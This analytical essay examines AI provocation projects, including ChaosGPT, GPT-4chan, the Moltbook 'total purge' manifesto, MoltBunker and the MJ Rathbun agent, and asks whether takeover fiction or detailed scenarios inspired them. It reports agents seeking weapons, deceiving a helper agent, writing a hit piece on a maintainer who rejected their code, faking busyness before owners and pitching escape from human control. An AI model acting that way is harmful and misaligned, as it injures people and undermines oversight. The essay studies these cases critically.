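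If somebody ran ChaosGPT in Texas today, the goal of destroying humanity might not fall under this section of the law, because the section is about inciting people and that goal has the AI do the harm itself. The fourth goal fits better, since it involves brainwashing followers "to carry out its evil agenda". A court would still have to decide whether typing goals into somebody else's scaffold counts as deploying an AI system, and whether a person who is joking "intentionally aims" to incite anyone.

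Several proposals would put more responsibility on companies. Forkast reports on a plan in Florida to apply the state's law on aiding and abetting to AI, which could make a system's owners and distributors liable. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* proposes a new offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. These ideas might make companies more careful about whom they serve, but nobody would have been liable for ChaosGPT, because it led to no known crime and no damage.

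Krook (2026) examines cases in which it is hard to hold anyone responsible. In one, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended, which fairly describes ChaosGPT's maker. In another, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and the agents hire people to help, whose liability would probably depend on what they knew. ChaosGPT also sought human followers. If one of them had done something violent, a court would have faced a much harder question than any raised by a few menacing tweets.

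None of these measures makes it a crime merely to give an agent a destructive goal. A new offence could do that, and it would at least make clear that doing so for fun is unacceptable. But safety researchers sometimes give models hostile instructions to find out what they will do, and Mowshowitz wanted more such experiments. A law that spared the researchers would have to consider the person's intentions, their precautions and the actual danger, which would make it much like the existing law on attempts and recklessness.

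The commenter with the boulder thought the video would do a great deal for public awareness, and it had moved them in a way that earlier arguments had not. But they also wanted people to stop doing this sort of thing, because even a stupid agent might hit on a clever idea by accident. I find this persuasive, partly because another demonstration teaches people very little once everybody knows that somebody will tell an agent to destroy humanity, and a stronger agent makes it riskier.

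## Other provocation projects, from GPT-4chan to the Moltbook manifesto

In June 2022, ten months before the ChaosGPT video, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model that wrote racist abuse. Like ChaosGPT, it was a provocation, but it had no takeover story.

### GPT-4chan

Kilcher further trained GPT-J, a freely available model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan known for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) puts the number of posts at 134.5 million. Kilcher then used bots to post the model's output on the same board. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, The Gradient (2022) reports, and people there eventually guessed from the volume that a bot was at work.

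The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner wrote on Twitter that no ethics board would have approved an experiment like this on people. Kilcher called it a "prank" and said that people on /pol/ expected both bots and foul language. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the experiment.

He had also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site blocked access. Kilcher argued that nobody had shown any concrete harm and that older models could do the same things. That implies his release added little, but as The Gradient pointed out, a trained model with the code to run it saves a would-be harasser a lot of work. Hardly any story could help as much, because the reader would still have to build what it describes.

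GPT-4chan continued whatever text it was given, in the style of the board, and had no goals or plan. Its video still drew 143,000 views, roughly as many as ChaosGPT's first video, although Kilcher already had a large audience. So a hostile model can get attention without an extinction theme.

The takeover theme adds a villain with a goal and a threat so large that many people find it funny. A threat to everyone is easier to laugh off than racist posts, which insult particular people who may be reading them. This may be partly why Kilcher's critics talked about research ethics while many of ChaosGPT's viewers made jokes.

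### Moltbook and the "total purge"

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, but only AI agents are supposed to post while humans watch. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, had an agent named Clawd Clawderberg set it up and run it. "I have no idea what he's doing," Schlicht told NBC News, as quoted in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*.

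The agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that works with whichever language model its user prefers. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million agents by 2 February. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* counted only about 42,000 posts, so most of the agents can't have posted much.

The most notorious post was "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", by an agent named "evil". It called humans a failure, "made of rot and greed", and accused them of using AIs as slaves. The Standard's *AI social network Moltbook hosts 15m bots* quotes the lines "We are not tools. We are the new gods." The technology site nextpit describes a four-step plan for "total human extinction", for which the reasons include humanity's greed, weakness and treatment of the environment.

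The tech investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot and called it "terrifying". Landymore noted in *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* that people often brought up Skynet. The programmer Simon Willison was less impressed and said the bots were playing out science fiction from their training data.

ChaosGPT searched for weapons, but the reports describe the account "evil" only as posting. The interesting question is therefore whether a person or an AI wrote the post.

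### Three ways to write a manifesto

A person can get an agent to produce something like this without dictating any of it. OpenClaw stores an agent's persona in SOUL.md, a plain text file that a person can write or edit. The model starts each session with no memory of the last one, so it relies on this file and a few others for its identity and a record of what it has been doing.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that these files set what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. The result is "delegated agency", in which a human writes the instructions and the agent carries them out among other agents without anyone approving each post. An owner who writes that their agent despises humanity should expect its manifesto to express that view, though the exact wording may surprise them.

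The owner can also just give an order. Michael Riegler, a security researcher who sent a bot into Moltbook to collect data, told Science News Explores that someone could tell an agent to start a church. Anyone watching would then think the AI had founded a religion. Moltbook's instructions also suggested that agents start discussions about life as an agent.

Finally, a person could post without using the agent at all. Each agent had a key, a string of characters that identified it to the site. The owner had the key from the start, and anyone who had it could post in the agent's name. Moltbook set a test meant to keep humans out, but 10a Labs found that a person could solve it by hand.

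For the first few days, strangers could also get the keys. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to the internet, so anyone could read or change it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million keys among the exposed data. Somebody who had them could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform", Wiz's Gal Nagli told Infosecurity Magazine (*Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*). So even if evil's registered owner came forward, that wouldn't settle who wrote the manifesto.

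The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The numbers don't quite establish this, because one person can own 88 agents without directing any of them.

The evidence that people faked particular posts is better. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science reports that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Other people said they had posed as bots to write viral posts, including one founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Stewart's findings don't concern the manifesto, though, and a site with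 many fakes may also have some posts that agents wrote unprompted.

### Ning Li's timing study

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of agents' posts. The dataset contains 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents, covering the site's launch to 5 February.

The method depends on what OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. An agent wakes at set intervals, of at least four hours in Moltbook's case, checks the site and decides whether to post. Its posts should be fairly evenly spaced if nobody interferes, but a person who gives it extra orders at irregular times will make the spacing uneven.

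Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically are from the mean, so an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals scores zero.

Suppose two agents each post five times. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and the second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both have a mean gap of 4 hours. The first agent's standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, which gives a score of 0.7 ÷ 4, or about 0.18. The second agent's gaps differ from the mean by 3, 3, 3 and 9 hours. The squares of these differences average 27, so the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours and the score is 5.2 ÷ 4, or 1.3.

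Li called agents very regular if they scored below 0.3, regular from 0.3 to 0.5, mixed from 0.5 to 1, irregular from 1 to 2 and very irregular above 2. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running on its own, and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting. The first agent in the example would look autonomous and the second prompted.

The score required at least three posts, so it covered 7,807 agents, about a third of the total. Of these, 26.5 percent looked autonomous, 36.8 percent looked prompted and the rest were in between.

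Li then traced six viral themes, including machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to their first appearance. None started with an agent that looked autonomous. Three started with irregular posters and two with agents that had posted too little to score. The sixth, hostility to humans, started with an agent that scored 0.881, a mixed result.

An agent could get that score without any prompting. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and has a fixed probability *p* of posting each time. The mean number of heartbeats from one post to the next is 1/*p*, and the standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the score is √(1 − *p*). If the agent posts at 22 percent of its heartbeats, the score is about 0.88. In this range, an agent that posts selectively can have the same score as one that was prompted.

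In this simple model the score never goes above 1 in the long run, which supports Li's upper cut-off. But Moltbook was offline for part of the period, from 31 January to 3 February, because of the security hole. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, though the times given are almost 68 hours apart. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 1.9 and look strongly human-prompted. The study's description of the calculation doesn't mention leaving out this gap.

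Li used the shutdown as a natural experiment. When the site returned, the old keys no longer worked and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown to 0.14 percent after it, the largest proportional fall among the six themes. Li concluded that people had been keeping the anti-human content going.

A fall after the restart may be a sign of prompting, but it is weak evidence by itself because there are other explanations. Agents that ran on their own also needed their owners to reconnect them, and some owners had probably lost interest. Advertising grew from 20 to 28 percent of posts, leaving a smaller share for everything else. The share of posts containing "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 7 percent, which Li attributes to a disruption to the site's suggested topics.

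Li's main evidence is that irregular posters made up 87.7 percent of the agents posting in the first six hours after the shutdown ended, compared with 36.9 percent overall. However, any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record, which alone would raise its irregularity score. Some of the difference could therefore come from the shutdown itself.

Of the anti-human content, 96.6 percent appeared in new posts rather than replies. This makes it unlikely that the agents were talking each other into hating humanity. It is weaker evidence of human prompting, because an agent with a hostile persona file might also start its own threads, and the average share in new posts for all six themes was 91 percent.

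The most serious problem for anyone interested in the manifesto is how Li searched for anti-human content. The search terms included "obsolete" and "humans are", which would catch a post complaining that humans are asleep. The first poster found this way may not have written anything hostile. Li never identifies that poster as the account named evil, so the 0.881 may not be evil's score. For anti-human content in general, the data suggest that people were involved but don't prove it.

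A second version of the study followed on 12 February, with 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents. In it, Li reports that anti-human content fell further, to 0.06 percent, and moves the theme from "mixed" to "likely human". The score of the theme's first author was still 0.881, but the rule had changed so that a fall of more than half was enough by itself for the new label.

Other evidence weakened between versions. In the first, irregular posters were more likely to belong to Twitter accounts with no followers, which suggested throwaway accounts, but in the second, timing had no significant relationship with ownership or content. The second version also contradicts itself about whether prompted or autonomous agents returned first. Li admits having no posts of known origin to test the method on, and doing the work in a hurry with a lot of help from AI tools.

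### MoltBunker and other ways to make money

Few anti-human posts on Moltbook could do damage. 10a Labs classified 18.28 percent of 228,684 Moltbook posts as harmful, but most of these were manipulative or abusive. Only 3,378 were explicitly malicious, such as those promoting scams or attempting to steal passwords. 10a Labs put anti-human rhetoric in the broad "manipulative" category, along with flattery and appeals to fear.

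MoltBunker combined the takeover theme with what looks like an ordinary scam. Riegler came across it on 2 February, described as a service that would free agents from human control, so that they could copy themselves without limit and nobody could delete them. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying themselves, quotes MoltBunker's promise to work "without centralized gatekeepers".

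Copying an OpenClaw agent means copying the text that makes it distinctive, about 50 kilobytes, and the copy would still need a language model to work. The essay compares the danger to that of computer viruses, which are expensive and hard to get rid of but don't threaten civilisation.

It also judges that MoltBunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam that will never work. Riegler largely agreed and told Science News Explores how the scam might work: agents would see the service as a way to survive and pay for it in cryptocurrency, and somebody would pocket the money. If they are right, MoltBunker used the idea of an escaping machine as a sales pitch. Both views are informed guesses, though, and neither source described a victim.

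However, one scam on Moltbook seems to have worked without any talk of freedom or extinction. SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered* describes bob-p2p, an add-on promoted to agents there as a marketplace. It made them buy worthless tokens.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published an attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh.

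The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later, calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Most of their messages to the agent were only a few words long. Shambaugh notes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, that the operator never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

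They did publish its persona file. It contained flattery about the agent's programming and encouragement to have strong opinions and stand its ground, but no instruction to attack anybody. Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly because it was so ordinary. It's unclear how much of it the operator wrote, because OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator could not say when two of the more combative lines had appeared.

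Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent worked almost continuously for 59 hours, wrote long posts faster than a person could have, and later apologised, which a troll would have had little reason to do. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody can check their story.

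In discussing the last possibility, The Shamblog wrongly cites the Tsinghua study as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity. In the study's second version, 54.8 percent is the share of irregular posters among agents with at least five posts. The irregular posters were less than a tenth of all agents in the data, and irregular posting doesn't show that a human was writing.

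If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun's smear was an accident, since the operator had asked for bug fixes. If the operator ordered the attack, it was deliberate harassment, but it still didn't involve a takeover story. The case matters here mostly because it shows that an agent can do something hostile even when its persona file contains little hostility.

### What the makers wanted

Two smaller projects, 4claw and Automaton, also belong in the comparison. Tom's Guide's *The 6 weirdest things to come out of the viral OpenClaw AI* describes 4claw as an imitation of 4chan where agents post deliberate rubbish. Automaton is a plan to create self-copying agents and release them into the world. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions it in a scathing footnote and adds that Vitalik Buterin, a well-known figure in cryptocurrency, tried to explain to Automaton's creator why the plan was a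 bad idea.

| Project | Most likely motive | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Joke, attention | Fairly good: Kilcher called it a prank and expected some backlash |
| ChaosGPT | Attention | Moderate: the maker sought an audience but never explained why |
| "Total purge" manifesto | Joke or attention, if a person was behind it | Very thin: the author is unknown |
| MoltBunker | Money | Thin: two informed guesses and no known victim |
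| bob-p2p | Money | Good: researchers examined what the add-on did |
| 4claw | Joke | Fairly good: the site's own instructions are a joke |
| MJ Rathbun | Curiosity | Thin: the word of an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their role |
| Automaton | Enthusiasm for the idea | Thin: a critic's brief description |

None of the makers in the table is known to have meant their project as a warning, but other people drew warnings from the projects afterwards. One of Kilcher's defenders said that GPT-4chan would raise awareness, and *Personality Self-Replicators* thanks "whoever or whatever wrote Moltbunker" for making the threat clear. ChaosGPT and the manifesto could still have been meant as warnings, since a maker who wanted to alarm people into caution might well have kept quiet about it.

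Malice on the scale the manifesto describes is also hard to find. The people behind bob-p2p were willing to rob strangers, and MJ Rathbun's operator may have been willing to hurt one, but the only evidence that anyone wanted everyone dead is the text the agents produced. As Li acknowledges, timing data can't reveal motive, because a malicious person and a performance artist could prompt an agent in exactly the same way.

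Curiosity and enthusiasm are easy to overlook as motives because people can act on them without wanting to provoke anyone. They may also be the hardest motives to discourage, since someone who only wants to see what happens won't think they're doing anything hostile.

The people who spread a project may have quite different aims from its creator. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within about two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Shambaugh suspected opportunists with no connection to the agent. On Moltbook, Li found 118 identical posts that offered to trade upvotes under the slogan "No more humans", and classed them as spam.

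## The case that popular culture supplied everything

The simplest explanation for these projects is that their makers got the idea from films. The projects portray a machine that wants to wipe out humanity, thinks people are vermin, admires enormous bombs and announces all of this in public. Anyone who has watched *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* could come up with that without reading a forecast with dates and computing budgets.

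People who wrote about the projects quickly recognised the material from popular fiction. Outlook Business compared ChaosGPT to a science fiction film villain, and Fortune headed part of its Moltbook report "Skynet is not here, experts say". Tech Brew (2026) wrote that any version of Moltbook would probably include "a scary destroy-all-humans manifesto" because people love apocalyptic stories about robots. If so, writing the manifesto took little originality or reading.

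Provocations are also likely to use clichés, because they work only if the audience understands them without an explanation. The maker therefore has to use ideas the audience already has. In the detailed takeover scenarios, the AI spends much of the story being useful and hiding its goals. An agent that imitated this faithfully would look like an agent doing its job, which would not hold an audience for 25 minutes.

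### Twenty words from ChaosGPT's maker

Only the words a person wrote can show what that person had absorbed, because the model could add things the person had never read or watched.

ChaosGPT's maker supplied a name, a description and five goals, and The Decoder reports that the agent acted autonomously after that. The name, the description ("destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI") and the bare goals come to twenty words, of which only "AI" and the name have anything to do with computers. With "wizard" in place of "AI", the list would suit the villain of a fantasy novel, who also tends to want dominance, chaos and immortality.

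The source of the explanations attached to the goals is harder to trace. IFLScience treats them as part of the maker's instructions, including the claim that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction". They are smooth, complete sentences that describe the AI in the third person. Judging from that style, the maker may have asked a chatbot to expand a shorter list, but this is a guess. Either way, the maker kept the explanations, so they fitted the maker's idea of a villain.

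The explanations also contain the closest thing to theory in the project. The AI is supposed to accumulate resources and copy itself, and AI researchers have long argued that a capable system would have reason to seek resources and survival whatever its goal. But the explanations don't include that argument, and instead portray the AI as wanting power in the way villains usually do.

The model produced the rest, including the weapons search, the tweets and the attempt to deceive the helper agent. The Decoder also credits ChaosGPT with a rhyme that begins "I'm ChaosGPT, here to stay, Destroying humans, night and day". None of this output is evidence of what anyone had read.

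Vice contrasts ChaosGPT, which settled on nuclear war, with the indifferent paperclip maximizer. The contrast fails to separate ChaosGPT's hatred of humanity, which its maker chose, from the idea of using nuclear weapons, which came from the model.

The maker's choice of goal does suggest the influence of films. They asked for destruction directly, when they could have typed in a harmless goal and waited for it to go wrong, as other people did with paperclips. The bomb doesn't suggest any particular influence. The maker's twenty words didn't mention a weapon, and the model found the Tsar Bomba through an ordinary web search, as a model that had never encountered Skynet could have done.

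The model wrote the tweet calling humans destructive and selfish, but it may only have been rephrasing its instructions, since the explanation of the first goal had already mentioned a threat to the planet.

### How much of the manifesto came from a person

We know much less about who wrote what in the "total purge" manifesto. A person probably chose the account's name, "evil", and nextpit asks what else anyone would expect from a bot with that name. A persona file full of instructions may also have shaped the post, but nobody has published one. Even if Li is right that people were behind Moltbook's anti-human posts, a person could have prompted the manifesto with a single sentence and left the model to write the rest.

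A study of other Moltbook owners gives some idea of how much people usually contribute. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. About 45 percent of those surveyed had given their agent a persona, 53 percent had supplied their own material, and 28 percent had done neither. One interviewee drew on a long-standing interest in science fiction. Another fed his agent theology, slug biology and an invented religion, and was then surprised by themes that he had "never explicitly told it". An owner's interests can appear in an agent's posts, but so can much that the owner never supplied.

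Lai and colleagues also measured how varied the posts were by converting each one into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and calculating the distances between posts. The distance is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for two unrelated posts by different Reddit users. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, a single Reddit user's posts within a week scored 0.79 on average for variety, compared with 0.49 for a single Moltbook agent's. Agents also resembled each other more than Reddit users did. In the interviews, the agents that stood out tended to belong to people who had given them unusual material.

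This suggests a rough way to look for an owner's influence in a post. If an agent keeps bringing up slugs, somebody probably told it about them. We learn very little about the owner when an agent calls humans greedy and promises a future of steel, because most models would write something like that when told to be evil. The method is limited because Lai and colleagues didn't look for hostile accounts and surveyed only the owners of fairly distinctive agents. Moltbook also doesn't record whether a person drafted a post.

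An agent may not even stick to the character its owner gave it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which introduces a dataset of the site's content, cites earlier findings that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour from their training data and towards whatever gets upvotes. The Express Tribune reports that the manifesto received tens of thousands of upvotes, so an agent that followed the votes would have had reason to write similar posts.

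The manifesto's four headings are "The Human Plague", "Shatter The Cage", "The Final Deletion" and "The World of Steel". The first is close to a speech in *The Matrix* (1999), in which a program called Agent Smith tells a prisoner that human beings are a disease. The cage and the manifesto's complaint about slavery go back at least to *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labour. The last two headings sound like titles of *Terminator* films. Another agent replied that the manifesto was giving "edgy teenage energy", which seems fair.

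### The other purge posts

Later posts on Moltbook draw on the same takeover stories. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied about 1.08 million posts from an archive they exported in April 2026 and found a small set that called for humanity's extinction or enslavement. One, titled "Rise Up Machines: Subjugate Humanity and Enslave the Biological Error", addressed its readers as "sons of silicon and steel".

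Xu and colleagues also tracked insults such as "meatbags", a word familiar from Bender, the rude robot in the cartoon *Futurama*. They found 36 posts that used such an insult and received comments. In 11 of these, commenters used the same kind of insult, and five of those commenters had never done so before. This is very limited evidence that an agent can also pick up a hostile phrase from another agent, without its owner or a film being directly involved.

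Some of the material doesn't sound like a film. In one post, an agent complained about "alignment layers", meaning the training that makes a model behave as its developers want. In others, agents described human review as a bottleneck or human supervision as a security hole. This language comes from people who build and discuss AI systems, not from *The Terminator*, and language models have read a great deal of it.

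A few posts resemble the parts of detailed scenarios in which an AI deceives its overseers. In one, an agent boasted of running its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner came into the room, so that the owner would think it was working hard. Several other agents offered their own tricks. But office workers have long pretended to be busy when the boss is around, so the joke need not have come from AI research.

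The ordinary complaints about humans were even duller. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify general claims about people on Moltbook, and 5,248 of these judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. More than half of those were negative remarks about competence, for example that people are bad at remembering where they learned something. The agents mostly described humans as disappointing colleagues. So films can't account for all the hostility on the site, though ordinary writing about technology and work can account for most of the rest.

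### Comparing the projects with both kinds of story

The table compares ChaosGPT and the manifesto with popular takeover stories and with the three detailed scenarios: *AI 2027*, the Sable story and Gwern's story. For ChaosGPT, it separates the maker's contributions from the model's. For the manifesto, "none reported" means the press accounts contain nothing of the kind.

| Element | ChaosGPT | Manifesto | Popular stories | Detailed scenarios |
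|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hostility | Yes, from the maker | Yes | Common (*The Terminator*) | No, the AI hides its aims |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, from the model | None reported | Common (*The Terminator*) | Not what kills humanity in *AI 2027* |
| Humans as a plague | Yes, in the model's tweets | Yes, in a heading | Common (*The Matrix*) | No |
| World domination | Yes, from the maker | Yes | Common | Yes, as a means to other aims |
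| Immortality | Yes, from the maker | None reported | Common among villains | Only as survival, a means to other aims |
| Concealment until strong | In the model's notes, but it tweeted its plans | No | Sometimes (*Ex Machina*) | Yes |
| Gaining money and computing power | Only "resources", in an explanation | None reported | Rare (*Transcendence*) | Yes |
| Copying itself | Only in an explanation | None reported | Sometimes (*The Matrix Reloaded*) | Yes |
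| Speeding up AI research | No | None reported | Very rare | Yes, central to *AI 2027* |

Open hostility, nuclear weapons and the idea of humans as a plague match only the popular stories. They are also what most people remember about the two projects. World domination appears in both kinds of story, so it doesn't show which kind the makers knew. Immortality fits the popular stories better, because ChaosGPT's maker listed it as a goal in its own right, while the AIs in the detailed scenarios want to survive to achieve other goals.

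Every element that the projects share with the detailed scenarios also appears in films or novels, so no detailed scenario left a visible mark. The closest to an exception is ChaosGPT's note about concealing its true intentions, but the model wrote that note.

This comparison was always likely to favour popular culture as clearly as it seems to, because most of the elements that seem to belong to detailed scenarios also appear in fiction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a collection of decisions that AIs and robots make in books and on screen, includes a character from John Scalzi's novel *The Android's Dream* (2006) who hides both its existence and its move from one computer system to another. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot fakes affection for a man so that he will help it escape. The uploaded scientist in *Transcendence* (2014) makes a fortune by trading and spends it on a data centre.

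That leaves only the speeding up of AI research, and even this has a distant parallel in *Terminator 2* (1991), where engineers make rapid progress by studying a chip from the future, recovered from a wrecked Terminator. A maker could have read all three detailed scenarios closely, but a table like this would show it only if they had copied something as specific as a dated stage or a particular technique. With twenty words from one maker and perhaps one from the other, there was little room for such detail.

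### Why clichés say little about what someone has read

A person who writes in clichés may still know a subject well. In *RogueGPT*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) asked an altered version of ChatGPT about exterminating humanity. They cite plenty of technical work on language models, but they still headed that part of the paper "AI goes Skynet". If ChaosGPT's maker had mentioned Skynet, we would have learned little more than that they wanted people to get the reference.

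The sources are even harder to infer when makers want views, because they then have a reason to choose the most familiar version of an idea, whatever else they have read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of the people who might start such a project have read a detailed scenario, and that these people would use only film clichés 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for everyone else. If a project is made entirely of clichés, the chance that its maker has read a detailed scenario falls from 25 percent to about 18 percent, so the clichés are only weak evidence against a detailed source.

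A shared idea doesn't prove a shared source either. The manifesto's "human plague" sounds like Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, but the broadcaster David Attenborough also called humans a plague on the Earth, in a 2013 interview about population growth. The model that wrote the manifesto, if a model did write it, was probably trained on both remarks, along with thousands of angry comments to the same effect. The phrase was too common for us to say that it came from the film.

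A person may have written the whole manifesto without a model, in which case all of it is evidence of what that person had absorbed. This would support the popular-culture view, since the writer could have filled the page with anything and chose a plague, a cage and a world of steel.

A bigger weakness is that there are only two cases here. Both makers are anonymous, and neither has said what they had read or watched. The cases may not even be independent, because ChaosGPT was famous by 2026 and the models behind Moltbook's agents had very likely been trained on text about it. Some of what the Moltbook case seems to borrow from films could therefore come from ChaosGPT.

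## The case that detailed texts can add something

The comparison table shows no visible trace of a detailed takeover scenario in ChaosGPT or the Moltbook manifesto, but a maker who writes in clichés may still have read one. To judge how much that matters, we need a clearer account of what a text can do for a reader, and some cases in which people with worse intentions than ChaosGPT's maker drew on what they had read or heard.

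### How a scenario could be hazardous

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, divides the risks of spreading true information partly by the form the information takes.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. The equivalent in a takeover scenario would be a working technique described in enough detail to use. The three detailed scenarios contain plenty of figures, but hardly any that a reader could use this way. For example, knowing how much computing power the fictional Agent-1 needed doesn't give a reader access to a data centre.

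An idea hazard is a risk that a general idea creates, "even without a data-rich detailed specification". Some readers can work out the details themselves, and sometimes they only need to see that a thing is possible. The detailed scenarios contain ideas of this kind. One is that a hostile AI would do best to make itself useful and wait. By this measure, though, Auto-GPT was probably a bigger hazard than any of the stories, because it showed many hobbyists that they could run an agent at home.

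Drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data creates an attention hazard, even if the information is already in print. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm has countless options and has to search for the best one. Experts who publish their worst fears do part of that search, and the better the experts are, the more useful their work is to that person. The detailed scenarios fit this description closely. Kokotajlo and colleagues used their tabletop exercises to work out how things might go wrong, then published the answer as a story that people would want to read.

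A template hazard is the risk that comes from giving people something to copy. Bostrom's examples include bad role models, whom people may imitate without noticing. A takeover scenario can provide a character to copy, such as Sable, and a persona file is an obvious place for today's users to put one. However, whoever named a Moltbook account "evil" wasn't looking for a subtle character, and films offer much better-known characters than takeover scenarios do.

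Bostrom also thinks that a vivid description can set off a reaction that a dry account of the same event would not. He calls this an evocation hazard. *AI 2027* and the Sable story are deliberately vivid, so they may affect people in ways that a technical report wouldn't.

Bostrom calls it a mistake to conclude that further discussion of information is harmless because it is already public, which is the obvious defence of these scenarios. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an article about biological research, goes further. It argues that every citation of a public hazard makes dangerous technical details a little easier to find, and it leaves out some citations for that reason. Takeover scenarios contain few such details. If they raise a reader's chance of doing harm, they most likely do so by drawing attention to particular ideas.

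### Paperclips

Early users of Auto-GPT provide one clear example of a specialist idea becoming an agent's goal. In 2023 a commenter on an AI risk forum reported that people were streaming their experiments with the program almost around the clock in a voice chat on its Discord server, and that the task they tried most often was "make paperclips".

The goal comes from the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment Bostrom described in a 2003 philosophy paper. So people did take a goal from specialist writing and give it to real agents. No one can show that this has happened with *AI 2027*.

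The example is weaker than it looks because the paperclip idea was already part of popular culture. The player is the AI in *Universal Paperclips*, a popular browser game from 2017, and many Auto-GPT users may have known the idea from the game or from jokes about it. Users also took only a goal from the thought experiment. It explains why a harmless request might end badly but gives no steps for turning the world into paperclips, so the agents had to write their own plans.

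Another commenter recalled an agent that was told to produce paperclips, identified the danger and switched to studying the alignment problem, how to make AI systems do what people want. The commenter couldn't remember where they had seen this but thought the agent might have been BabyAGI, another early scaffold. They suggested that paperclips and AI risk are so closely linked in internet writing that the model had followed the association, helped by its safety training.

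If that is right, specialist writing changed what an agent did, but through the model's training data rather than anything the user had read. It also pushed the agent toward safer behavior. The commenter took little comfort from this, since an agent has such safeguards only if its model does, and even then they are unreliable.

A third commenter wrote a kill switch for Auto-GPT after reading a long essay about the dangers of such agents. This may be the clearest case of detailed writing about AI danger leading a hobbyist to build something, in this case a safety feature. The commenter had also written an article about how computer worms might use language models, a reminder that the same curiosity can also lead to ideas that could help attackers.

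### *The Turner Diaries*

For evidence about people who really wanted to kill, we have to look outside AI. *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel by the American neo-Nazi William Luther Pierce, came out as a book in 1978. It is written as the diary of a member of a white supremacist group that overthrows the government and then commits genocide. *The Turner Legacy* (Berger, 2016) ties the novel to at least 200 murders in at least 40 terrorist attacks and hate crimes.

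A single attack, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, accounts for 168 of the deaths in that total. Berger's table counts people "reportedly killed by readers" of the novel, whether or not the novel led to their deaths. In some cases the only reported link is that investigators found a copy. The table includes the British politician Jo Cox, although Berger says that investigators had cited no direct evidence that the novel influenced the man accused of killing her.

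Other counts are looser still. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Turner Diaries' Ties to Extremists* gives a total of 248 deaths from three attacks, in the United States, Norway and the United Kingdom. That total adds up only if it includes the 77 people Anders Breivik killed in Norway in 2011. Berger considers Breivik's link to the novel speculative because his manifesto doesn't mention it.

The better cases show definite borrowing. In the early 1980s Robert Mathews founded a group called first the Organization and then the Order, both names from the novel. Members called the book their "Bible", and Mathews kept scores of copies in storage and used one to recruit a former Klansman. The group supported itself by robbery and later by counterfeiting, loosely as the characters do, and it murdered at least three people. Mathews had been leading militias since he was a teenager, so he didn't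 need the novel to make him want an armed rebellion, but it gave him a name, a recruiting tool and a rough plan.

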